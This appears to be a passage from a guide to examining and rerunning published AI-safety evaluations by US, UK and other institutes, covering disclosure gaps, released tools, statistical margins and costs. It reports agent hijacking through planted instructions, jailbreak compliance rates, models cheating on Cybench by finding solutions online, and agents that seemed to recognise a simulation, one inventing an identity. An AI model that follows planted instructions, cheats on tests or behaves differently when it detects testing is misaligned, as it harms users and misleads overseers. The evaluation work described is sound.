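The missing items matter more for some claims than for others. According to NIST, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. Even if testers had used only 50 requests on each side, the confidence intervals would be roughly 84% to 98% and 3% to 19%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The test settings could matter more. If CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers but reached some American models through their developers' services, filters on those services might explain part of the difference.

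The announcement also states that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity. The 20% could be relative or in percentage points. If DeepSeek's model solved 50 tasks out of 100, the American one solved more than 60 on the first reading and more than 70 on the second. On CAISI's 15-task version of CVE-Bench, 20 percentage points is only three tasks. It is also unclear whether "the best U.S. model" was the same one throughout. If CAISI picked the highest of four scores on each benchmark, luck would slightly favour the American side.

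The finding on hijacking has a similar gap. Hijacking means planting malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading American models. That ratio could mean rates of 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would treat those cases very differently.

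Later disclosures can fill some of the gaps. In its December 2025 review of cheating, NIST reported that GPT-5, one of the four American models in the September comparison, had solved Cybench tasks in three instances by finding solutions online, while DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 had never done so. If the comparison included those runs, GPT-5's score was too high, though probably only slightly. A reader of the announcement could not have known to ask about internet access.

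CAISI's interests also matter here. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates", and NIST described CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI also works with American developers on testing and research. These ties give readers a reason to ask how CAISI chose the benchmarks and comparison models, which CAISI doesn't explain in the announcement. They aren't evidence that anyone miscounted, and many of the findings may be right.

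The biggest problem with the British summary is that it doesn't name the models, which makes its claims harder to check. UK AISI reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. That average can rise because models improved or because the institute tested a larger share of strong ones. Readers need the names and individual scores to tell which happened, and they need the names to test the same models themselves. The institute may have a good reason for leaving them out, since developers share unreleased models with it voluntarily.

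The summary also put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at about eight months. UK AISI's later work on token budgets put it at three months or less. Part of the difference may be real acceleration, and some may come from different tasks, models or budgets. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell how much each contributed.

### When a report meets every norm

Suppose an institute publishes a report on its 50 hacking tasks. The report names the exact model and provider, and gives the prompts, tools, token budget and number of runs. It lists the results by task number, with intervals, and explains its own limits and the institute's relations with the developer. The institute keeps the tasks and transcripts private because they would help attackers, and it states this reason in the report. This report would meet every standard in the Canadian post.

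Outsiders still could not reproduce the result, because they would have no practice servers to run the model on. If the developer had withdrawn that version, they would not have the model either. The guidance allows for this. ISED asks evaluators to enable replication "where feasible", and UK AISI reports agreement that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle".

These disclosures also wouldn't expose every faulty task. If someone had left the answer to task 17 in a setup script, outsiders would see only that the model succeeded in all ten attempts, which might look suspicious if it had failed on easier tasks.

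The DeepSeek evaluation is nearly the opposite. Its announcement omits half of the items on the checklist, but outsiders can reproduce part of the work. DeepSeek published the weights of all three models, and some of the 19 benchmarks are public. Anyone who finds out which public benchmarks CAISI used, and with what settings, can rerun them.

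## Finding out which tools, datasets and transcripts are public

An outsider who wants to rerun any part of the DeepSeek evaluation first has to find out which tests CAISI used and whether the materials are available. This means tracing a claim in the report to a repository (an online store of code and data that keeps a history of changes) and checking what it contains. The claim about hijacking is a good example because CAISI's announcement did not name the test.

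### Following a claim to its materials

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post from January 2025, identifies AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, as the framework CAISI used. It also links to the repository for CAISI's own version, AgentDojo-Inspect. About a year later, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI added that attackers could more easily trick DeepSeek's models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI may plausibly have used AgentDojo-Inspect to test DeepSeek's models, because it includes tasks on phishing and on running an untrusted program, but a reader would have to confirm that in the full report.

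On 24 November 2026, NIST's home page for CAISI, the US center, listed the center's duties, a blog post on cheating, and the assessment of GLM-5.2, but no tools or datasets. The federal data catalogue is more useful and has an entry for AgentDojo-Inspect. Most of UK AISI's code is on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account UKGovernmentBEIS. The account is easy to overlook because it is named after BEIS, a department that the government abolished in 2023.

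The licence sets out whether outsiders may copy, change and republish the material. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's catalogue entry, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, links to NIST's general licence. A licence for the code doesn't guarantee access to the data. Inspect Evals, a British collection of ready-to-run benchmarks, has the permissive MIT licence, so anyone may use its code. But according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, the dataset for one benchmark, a test of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, is no longer available because of a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving.

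The catalogue entry for AgentDojo-Inspect was updated on 30 September 2025, the day NIST announced the DeepSeek results, but it gives 6 February 2025 as the date of the last change to the data. The September date therefore does not show that CAISI released code to accompany the results. If CAISI wrote new tasks or attacks for DeepSeek after February, they would not be in that version. The repository's history would show whether CAISI added anything later.

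The software version matters because evaluation tools change quickly. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists eleven versions of Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several of the changes could affect scores. One corrected two scorers that had given full marks whenever the target answer turned into an empty string during processing. Another fixed the order of text and images in some prompts, and UK AISI warned that rerunning those tests might give different results.

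A report needs to give the version of Inspect as well as the version of the benchmark. The latest release of UK AISI's benchmark collection, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), works with any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards, so two people who install it a few weeks apart may run the same questions with different scorers.

The reader can then open the data files and count the tasks. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run on Inspect, lists 728 samples for the DevOps-Gym benchmark but describes it as having 729 tasks. It lists one sample for MLE-bench, which draws on 75 machine-learning competitions. Both discrepancies may have harmless explanations, but anyone comparing scores needs to know how many tasks each score covers.

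The same catalogue has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, each with 731 tasks. One blocks access to GitHub and hides each software project's history, so that models cannot copy the real fix. The description of the other version mentions no such protection. Some models had copied solutions to this benchmark from those sources, so the two versions could give quite different scores.

The final check is whether the test still runs. For a set of questions, an outsider can install the package, send a few questions to a cheap model and open the log. Agent tasks need more preparation because they often require copies of entire practice computers. The Inspect Evals maintainers recommend 100 GB of free disk space for the whole collection. Most tests need half a gigabyte of memory, but some need up to 32 GB. Tests can also stop working when the software around them changes. One science benchmark in the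 collection doesn't run on the two newest Python versions the maintainers list, because a component it needs is installed only on older ones.

### Releases that look more complete than they are

An institute may publish a tool without the tasks it ran on that tool. UK AISI did this with Inspect Cyber, a package for building hacking tests. The institute's staff had used the package for several months on tests that ranged from short puzzles to simulations of company networks and critical national infrastructure. Outsiders can use Inspect Cyber to build their own networks, but the release doesn't include the institute's networks.

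Developers also commonly publish only part of a dataset. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan developed AgentHarm to test whether agents will carry out malicious requests, such as those involving fraud or harassment. *AgentHarm* (2024) describes 440 tasks based on 110 behaviours, with 44 set aside for tuning, 264 in a public test set and 132 in a private one. The developers use the private set for future evaluations and to check whether contamination is affecting results.

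An outsider who reruns the public test may therefore be checking a score that came from the private one. The two scores could differ by chance even without contamination. If the model complies with about half of the requests and the tasks are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{264}+\frac{0.25}{132}}\approx 0.10,$$

or about ten percentage points. But the tasks are not independent, because several of them share each behaviour. If there were four versions of every behaviour and a model always treated all four alike, the margin would be twice as wide. A modest gap between the public and private scores would then reveal little about contamination.

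Some announcements describe unfinished work. Inspect Evals lists PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, as a work in progress. *Dioptra*, NIST's description of its testing platform, lists access controls as "coming soon". Until the files or features appear, a reader should count them as missing and note the date they checked.

An institute may also describe a dataset on a web page without offering it for download. The wording sometimes helps to show whether it is available. In UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts, Transect and optstop appear as "open-source" tools, while RepliBench and SandboxEscapeBench appear as benchmarks, with no mention of whether they are public. To find out, the reader has to open each post and look for a working link to the data.

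### What UK AISI has released

Inspect is UK AISI's most widely used release. The institute published it on 10 May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), which called it the first platform of its kind from a state-backed body. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) gives its licence as MIT and describes its three main parts:

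- **Datasets** hold the prompts and target answers.
- **Solvers** put each task to the model.
- **Scorers** assess the results.

For the chemistry question, the dataset would contain the question and its answer, "2", and the solver would send the question to the model. For the server task, the solver would be the scaffold that passes commands to the practice server.

Outsiders can read Inspect's code to see how its standard scorers work, and can write their own tests for it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, switched from its own framework to Inspect after a three-month trial. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and government institutions have adopted it too. Groups that use Inspect can more easily run each other's tests, if they share the tasks.

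Inspect also records each run in detail, so UK AISI already has transcripts of the tests it runs with it. The institute would have to check them for dangerous or confidential material before publishing them, but outsiders could then open them with a free viewer.

In November 2024 UK AISI added Inspect Evals, which it built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. According to Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the collection began with dozens of evaluations, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* (2026) lists more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks. UK AISI has also described the collection as having more than 200 evaluations, possibly because a single evaluation can include several tasks.

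Outsiders can use the collection to test a model on public benchmarks such as Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench. Most of the benchmarks come from universities, companies and other research groups rather than UK AISI. A benchmark's inclusion doesn't show whether UK AISI used it for an official finding or, if it did, which version it used.

The collection is no longer mainly a government project. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it, although the package released on 23 November 2026 still lists UK AISI as its author. Since 8 May 2026, the maintainers have accepted new evaluations only as links to code that other people host. This makes it easier to keep one test stable when another changes, but most quality checks on the linked tests inform users without preventing a listing. Outsiders who find a fault can upload the logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers will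 review them.

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* announced the playbook's release on 18 June 2026. The playbook explains how the institute runs evaluations on a large scale, including how it isolates untrusted code, manages calls to model providers and hosts large open-weight models. It links to open-source code "where it exists". Another organisation could use the playbook to build a similar system, but it does not provide the tasks or settings behind a particular result.

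*RealityTest*, released ten days earlier, comes much closer to what an outsider needs. It tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. UK AISI collected 3,152 typed and spoken questions in five languages from people in 49 countries. It then tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in situations such as customer service, dating and scams. *RealityTest* gives results for named models. GPT-4o disclosed that it was AI in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%. The institute published the full dataset and the benchmark so that others could reproduce the results and test new models.

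The questions are especially important for this test because their wording explained 26% to 37% of the variation in the models' responses, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. Only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others tried questions such as "Are you married?" or asked for a cupcake recipe. Machine-generated questions were much less varied, even when the researchers compared only the direct ones. If UK AISI had only described its questions, an outsider who generated a new set to fit the description could have reached quite different results.

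The announcement mentions the dataset and benchmark but not the models' original replies. An outsider can rerun the test on any model that is still available, but without the original replies they cannot check whether UK AISI classified a particular reply correctly.

UK AISI has also released several smaller tools. ControlArena (October 2025) is for experiments on keeping untrustworthy models under control. Inspect Scout and Transect help people analyse transcripts. Optstop saves computing power by giving more runs to tasks with uncertain results and stopping early on the others. The number of runs may therefore differ between tasks, so a report would need to include the number for each task and the rule for stopping.

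### What the United States has released

AgentDojo-Inspect is the American release most closely connected to an official test. It lets AgentDojo run on Inspect, corrects some faulty tasks and removes other low-quality ones. It also adds tasks in which an attacker tries to steal large amounts of data or run a harmful program on the user's computer. An attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction.

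CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks specifically for that model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time on tasks the testers had set aside. The catalogue entry lists the new tasks and software among the additions to AgentDojo, but not these attacks. An outsider who ran only the existing attacks would probably find a success rate near 11% and might conclude the model was fairly safe.

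CAISI's post also breaks down the results for five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the pass@k formula would give a success rate of almost 100% with 25 attempts. The 80% figure suggests that, for at least one task, the attacks hardly ever worked. CAISI published a chart of the results for each task, which shows this variation directly.

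Dioptra is an older and more general platform from NIST. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported that open development began in 2022 and the first full release came on 26 July 2024. The platform takes snapshots of an experiment's materials and keeps a history of its inputs, so that other people can repeat and verify the experiment. The parts that NIST employees wrote have no copyright in the United States. NIST licenses the parts it holds copyright to, including work by contractors, under Creative Commons terms that allow reuse with attribution. An outsider could use Dioptra to organise a reproduction, but would have to supply the model and the test.

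The official record is also out of date. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* (2024) has a modification date of 24 July 2024, although NIST has since released version 1.1.0. Someone who relied on the record might think the project had been idle since July 2024.

The US institute contributed to CVE-Bench but does not own it. The benchmark comes from a laboratory at the University of Illinois and tests whether agents can exploit 40 serious flaws in web applications. SourcePulse's *cve-bench*, a third-party summary, lists the institute's contribution and notes that the developers have not released all of the working exploits. Withholding exploits makes misuse harder, but it also means outsiders cannot simply run a working exploit for every task to confirm that it can be solved.

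Ecosyste.ms' *CVE-Bench* lists the benchmark's licence as Apache 2.0, which permits reuse and modification, and its last change as 10 January 2026. Ecosyste.ms made its copy the next day, so the copy would not show later changes. Scores depend heavily on the version used. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post from the developers, reports that two fixes that stopped agents from cheating reduced success rates by up to 32.5%. Even someone with the right version would not be running the test CAISI used, because CAISI's private version includes its own tasks.

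### Other countries

Singapore's main public release is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. The AI Verify Foundation, which the government's digital agency set up, published it in May 2024. The developers keep the software and the test data in separate repositories, so an outsider needs to check the version and date of both. Japan's institute has also published an open-source evaluation tool.

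Materials from other institutes mostly have to be searched for separately. Canada's guidance on reporting is public, but it is advice and contains no tests. The British and American records do not establish what South Korea, France, Australia, India, the EU AI Office and China's counterpart have made public, so the absence of these institutions from the table below does not mean they have released nothing. Joint projects may be a good place to look, since one institute may publish the materials for several. In July 2025, for example, UK AISI reported on an international exercise to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks.

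### What the institutes release and what they keep

The table covers the main releases. The last column gives the latest date in the records available in late November 2026, and a dash marks anything those records do not settle.

| Institute | Tool or collection | Own tasks or data | Named results | Transcripts | Licence | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Inspect | None | None | None, but it records users' own runs | MIT | 31 October 2026 |
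| UK AISI and partners, now Generality Labs | Inspect Evals | Mostly other groups' benchmarks | — | — | MIT | 23 November 2026 |
| UK AISI | Engineering Playbook | None | None | None | — | 18 June 2026 |
| UK AISI | RealityTest | 3,152 questions and the benchmark | Yes | — | — | 8 June 2026 |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan | AgentHarm | 264 public test tasks, 132 private | — | — | — | 2024 |
| CAISI | AgentDojo-Inspect | New hijacking tasks and a command-line environment | Yes, in the blog post | None listed | NIST's general licence | 6 February 2025 |
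| NIST | Dioptra | None | None | None | Creative Commons for some parts | Version 1.1.0, undated |
| University of Illinois, with the US institute | CVE-Bench | 40 tasks, some exploits withheld | — | — | Apache 2.0 | 10 January 2026 |
| Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | Moonshot | Test data in a separate repository | — | — | Apache 2.0 | — |

The British and American institutes have released their tools more readily than the tasks behind their official findings. UK AISI published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but none of the releases in the table contains the institute's own cyber tasks or simulated networks. CAISI used the benchmarks PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the American tools Dioptra and AgentDojo-Inspect include neither. NIST also keeps the test material closed in its newer programme for testing models on blind data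 (Bordoloi, 2026).

Tools are easier to release than datasets. A set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train models on it. A program that sends questions to a model contains no dangerous information and stays useful when developers know about it. Publishing the program also brings outside help. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, one such program.

RealityTest supports the explanation that the institutes withhold data only because of danger or contamination, since its questions would be of little use to an attacker and UK AISI published all of them. AgentDojo-Inspect is a mixed case. CAISI published tasks about stealing data and running harmful programs, but the public record doesn't list the attacks that worked best. These are only a few examples, and nobody outside the institutes knows how many harmless datasets they have kept private, so the releases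 can't rule out other reasons for withholding data.

Partners can divide up a single dataset, as they did after a public hacking competition hosted by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. The organisers released the competition software and 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. None of these attacks worked on the closed models. Developers received the data on their own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full dataset. Outsiders can use the public part to build similar tests, but they can't reproduce the comparison of all 13 models.

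Transcripts are even harder to find than tasks. UK AISI has published tools for reading them, but none of the listed releases is known to include a complete set of transcripts from an official model assessment. CAISI has published excerpts and counts from its own tests. One excerpt comes from a Cybench run in which GPT-5 found the solution online, and NIST's accompanying chart also shows one such case for OpenAI's o3. The models made different numbers of attempts at the 40 tasks, so readers can't compare their rates without knowing how many attempts each model made.

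## Running a published evaluation again

Question sets are the easiest tests to rerun because they need no practice servers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Anyone can run it from Inspect Evals, the public collection that UK AISI started. Suppose an institute has reported that a model scored 87% on GPQA-Diamond, and an outsider wants to check whether the same procedure gives that score again.

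### Fixing the set-up

The outsider first sets the model's exact version, the provider and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both scores and costs, according to the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). If the institute used high effort but didn't report it, an outsider who accepts a medium default will probably get a lower score and may wrongly blame the institute for the difference.

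The outsider then needs to know which task set the evaluation used. GPQA also has a larger set of 448 questions, so the name "GPQA" alone doesn't identify which questions the score covers. The outsider also needs the version of the test code, since maintainers correct questions and scorers.

The system prompt is the instruction sent with every question, for example to reason step by step or to answer at once. If the report omits it, an outsider has to guess, and the guess could raise or lower the score by several points. One model's score also varied by several points across the four software libraries described earlier.

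A report that gives only the temperature may leave out another setting that mattered, since several settings together control a model's choice of words. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a higher temperature hurt one model and barely affected another. They suspected that the second model's other settings were already keeping it to likelier words.

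GPQA-Diamond usually needs no scaffold. But if the institute let the model search the web, the model may have found the questions with their answers, in which case an outsider who runs the evaluation without search will get a lower score. A low token limit can also reduce the score. If the model runs out of tokens on 12 questions it would have got right, the score falls by six points. So can a scorer that accepts only one answer format. If it looks for "ANSWER: C" and the model writes "The answer is (C)" on ten questions, the model loses five points for correct answers.

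Finally, the outsider needs to know the number of runs and the rule for combining them. Averaging five runs may give a lower score than taking a majority vote across them. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, averaging gives it 60% of the mark on average, while a majority vote over five runs gives it the full mark about 68% of the time.

### Starting with a known case

A rerun can fail because the outsider made a mistake, so it makes sense to test the set-up first on a model whose score others have published. The Network recommends alternating small trial runs with larger ones until the evaluator is confident that everything works.

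Twenty questions are enough to reveal a serious fault. A score near 25% means the model is doing no better than guessing, and a score near zero usually means the scorer cannot read the answers. But twenty questions can't confirm a score of 87%, because the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. The outsider has to run the known model on all 198 questions to do that. If its score is far from the published one, the fault probably lies in the set-up, and it is too early to doubt the institute's claim about the other model.

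### Comparing two scores

ISED's example of one model with 83 correct answers out of 100 and another with 87 can be taken a step further. Instead of checking whether the two intervals overlap, a reader can calculate a margin for the difference. For scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions each, treated as separate random samples, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times0.17+0.87\times0.13}{100}}\approx 0.10.$$

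The second model scored 4 points higher than the first, but the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points. The second model could be anywhere from about 14 points better to 6 points worse, so the scores don't show that the models differ or that they are equally good.

The margin shrinks as the number of tasks grows:

| Tasks in each test | Margin for a difference between 83% and 87% |
|---|---|
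| 100 | 9.9 points |
| 198 | 7.0 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. A gap of 4 points would exceed it only with more than about 610.

Running the same 100 questions ten times also produces 1,000 answers, but it is not a substitute for 1,000 questions. Suppose the model always gets 76 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on the other 14, so that its average score is 83%. Ten runs will show quite precisely how it does on those 14. They won't show whether another 100 questions would include 10 that it always gets wrong, or 20. If the model has a chance $p_i$ of answering question $i$, and the evaluator runs $n$ questions $k$ times each, the variance of the score is approximately

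$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{k}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right].$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from chance variation in the answers. More runs reduce only the second. In this example, the terms inside the brackets are 0.106 and 0.035 for a single run, so one run of 100 questions has a margin of 7.4 points. Ten runs of the same questions reduce the margin to 6.5 points, while one run of 1,000 questions reduces it to 2.3.

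Repeated runs are more useful in a reproduction, because the outsider and the institute use the same questions and only random variation in the model's answers separates their scores. With the model above, two single runs of the same 100 questions should agree to within about 5 points, and two averages of ten runs each should agree to within about 1.6. A gap of 4 points between those averages would be good evidence that the two procedures differ somewhere, though it would be very weak evidence about which of two models is better.

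Before starting, the outsider should decide how many runs to do and how large a gap from the published result will count as a disagreement. Otherwise it is easy to keep changing the prompt until the result matches the published number.

If the gap is too large, the next step is to read the transcripts, starting with the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. An outsider who has only their own transcripts can find answers that their scorer misread or their token limit cut short, but can't check whether the institute made the same mistakes. Government institutes have had this problem with each other and solved it by sharing their logs.

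### The institutes' joint tests

The Network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn about methods. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their results on two public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

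| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error for that difference is about 2 points. The institutes shared code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the token limit and to how the software extracted answers. Singapore's corrected score differs from the American one by 0.2 points.

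The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, which is about the margin of error for two separate samples. Both institutes used the same questions, so the true margin of error is probably smaller, and the gap may reflect a remaining difference in procedure, perhaps the British team's choice of worked examples.

The three institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0 to see how much the prompts mattered, and their F1 scores spread over more than nine points. (F1 combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds.) The scores could differ without anyone making a mistake, and any of the institutes could have published its own as the model's score on SQuAD2.0. The benchmarks and the model's weights are public, but the write-up describes the American prompt only as "prescriptive", so an outsider could not reproduce the prompt from that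 description.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The full report on safety in different languages, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to find out whether the set-up affected the results.

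The scorer was a large source of uncertainty. A second model marked the answers, and then people checked them. The model's marks differed from the human ones on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information anyway. People's verdicts could also depend on where they lived. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired in 2016.

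The institutes put the datasets in the public repository for Moonshot, Singapore's testing toolkit. An outsider could run them but would struggle to reproduce the scores. Vij and colleagues label the results "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which, and they don't name the model that did the marking. The headline figures also depend on human judgements, so an outsider would need annotators for each language. It is also unclear exactly which models were tested, because the report gives both a size of 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the Mistral Large weights that Mistral released in 2024 have 123 billion.

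The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) later looked further into how agents leak data during ordinary use, a problem they traced back to this exercise.

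The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also reports. They ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a public set of 79 hacking puzzles. All three began with ten runs per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to a command line and Python. Each then changed different settings.

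Most of the changes had little effect. New prompts made no significant difference, and when the testers removed the Python tool, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes, although UK AISI later found large gains from higher limits with stronger models. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, as expected if most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tasks themselves. A single run would still have been unreliable. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others.

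The testers found from the transcripts that some failures had nothing to do with hacking ability. In one Intercode task, the agents had to download a file, but their practice computer couldn't reach the site, and both models failed all ten attempts. The testers could open the same file in an ordinary browser, so an outsider with a working connection might get a higher score with the same model on the same task. Another prompt had the wrong name for the file agents needed, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

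Outsiders can reuse some of the exercise's materials even though its models are anonymous. Both benchmarks are public, and Seah and colleagues link to the repository with CAISI's version of Cybench, which the institutes used. But they contradict themselves on the effect of temperature. In the main analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not, while the closing list of findings has the models the other way round. An outsider who knew the models' names could settle this with a few days of testing.

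### What a matching score proves

If the outsider follows the reported procedure and gets 87%, within the margin they set beforehand, they have good evidence that the procedure gives the reported number. The institute probably didn't miscount, pick an unusually lucky run or leave out a setting that matters much. The evidence is weaker if the report omitted the prompt and the outsider tried twenty prompts before one produced 87%, because with that many tries they might have matched a wrong number just as easily.

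Reproducing a published score doesn't prove that the test measures the danger it is linked to. GPQA-Diamond measures how often a model picks the right option in difficult science questions. An institute might cite the result in a discussion of chemical weapons, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and rerunning the questions doesn't test whether the model can help with those.

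In the third joint exercise, Model E used the same scaffold on two sets of hacking tasks, and solved about 67% of Intercode's and about 10% of Cybench's. A rerun might reproduce either figure exactly, and a report could give either as the model's "success rate on hacking tasks". A reader who saw only the Intercode figure would think the model far more dangerous than one who saw only the Cybench figure.

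The tests for leaks had a similar problem. Model B handled sensitive information more safely in Farsi than in English, by about 8 percentage points. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, because its tools failed more often. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Someone who reran the test would get the same score, even if it reflected weak Farsi rather than safer behaviour.

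Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the English part of that exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One agent made up an identity and applied for a social security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. A rerun contains the same clues, so it can't show what the agent would do with a real application form. Finding that out would take a replication with more realistic tasks, or evidence from actual use.

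### Why an old result may be impossible to rerun

A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw a version when a newer one replaces it, and then nobody outside the company can rerun a test of the old version. Outsiders can reproduce CAISI's hijacking results for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, only while some provider still offers that version. Testing its successor is not a substitute, because the old finding may have been right even if the successor resists the attacks.

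A developer may also withdraw the model that scores the answers. The outsider then has to use another model, which may mark more strictly or more leniently. Test materials can become unavailable too, as one public mathematics dataset did after a copyright notice. Any task that needs a file from someone else's website will stop working if that file is removed.

Outsiders can keep running a model with open weights after its developer withdraws it, but running a large one is still expensive. The weights of Llama-3.1 405B alone take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Compressing them saves space but can change the evaluation score.

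Agent tests are expensive whichever model they use. Ten runs of GPQA-Diamond at 10,000 tokens per answer would take about 20 million tokens, while ten runs of the agent tests Cybench and Intercode at 2.5 million tokens per attempt could take almost 3 billion. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the GPQA-Diamond runs would cost about $40 and the agent runs nearly $6,000. UK AISI has used a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, which would raise the maximum for the agent runs to about $119,000. Actual bills would usually be lower, because many attempts end early and providers often charge less for text that the model has already read.

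Failed attempts take up much of the time needed to run an evaluation again. In the third exercise, they typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so tests that are hard for a model also tend to be slow. The institutes had time to try only two alternative prompts and two changes of tools. If three government bodies had to cut their plans short, a university group will often have to as well.

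An outsider could save money by doing five runs per task instead of ten, which reduced precision only slightly in the joint exercise, or by running a random half of the tasks and accepting a wider margin of error. The Network regards it as an open question whether these cheaper versions count as good practice. Seah and colleagues used logs to estimate scores for smaller token limits without running the models again, counting a success only if the agent had finished within the smaller limit. If an institute published the number of tokens used in each attempt, an outsider who could afford only 500,000 tokens per attempt could compare their score with the institute's at that limit.

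Transcripts are still useful for some checks when the model is no longer available. Someone with the logs of Singapore's first GSM8K run could extract the misread answers correctly and recalculate the score, but couldn't complete the answers cut off by the token limit without the model.

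## Worked example: the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in late April 2026. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Outsiders can check a good part of this claim because anyone can download V4 Pro and CAISI explained its method in some detail, but the rest depends on tests they cannot run.

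### How CAISI rated the models

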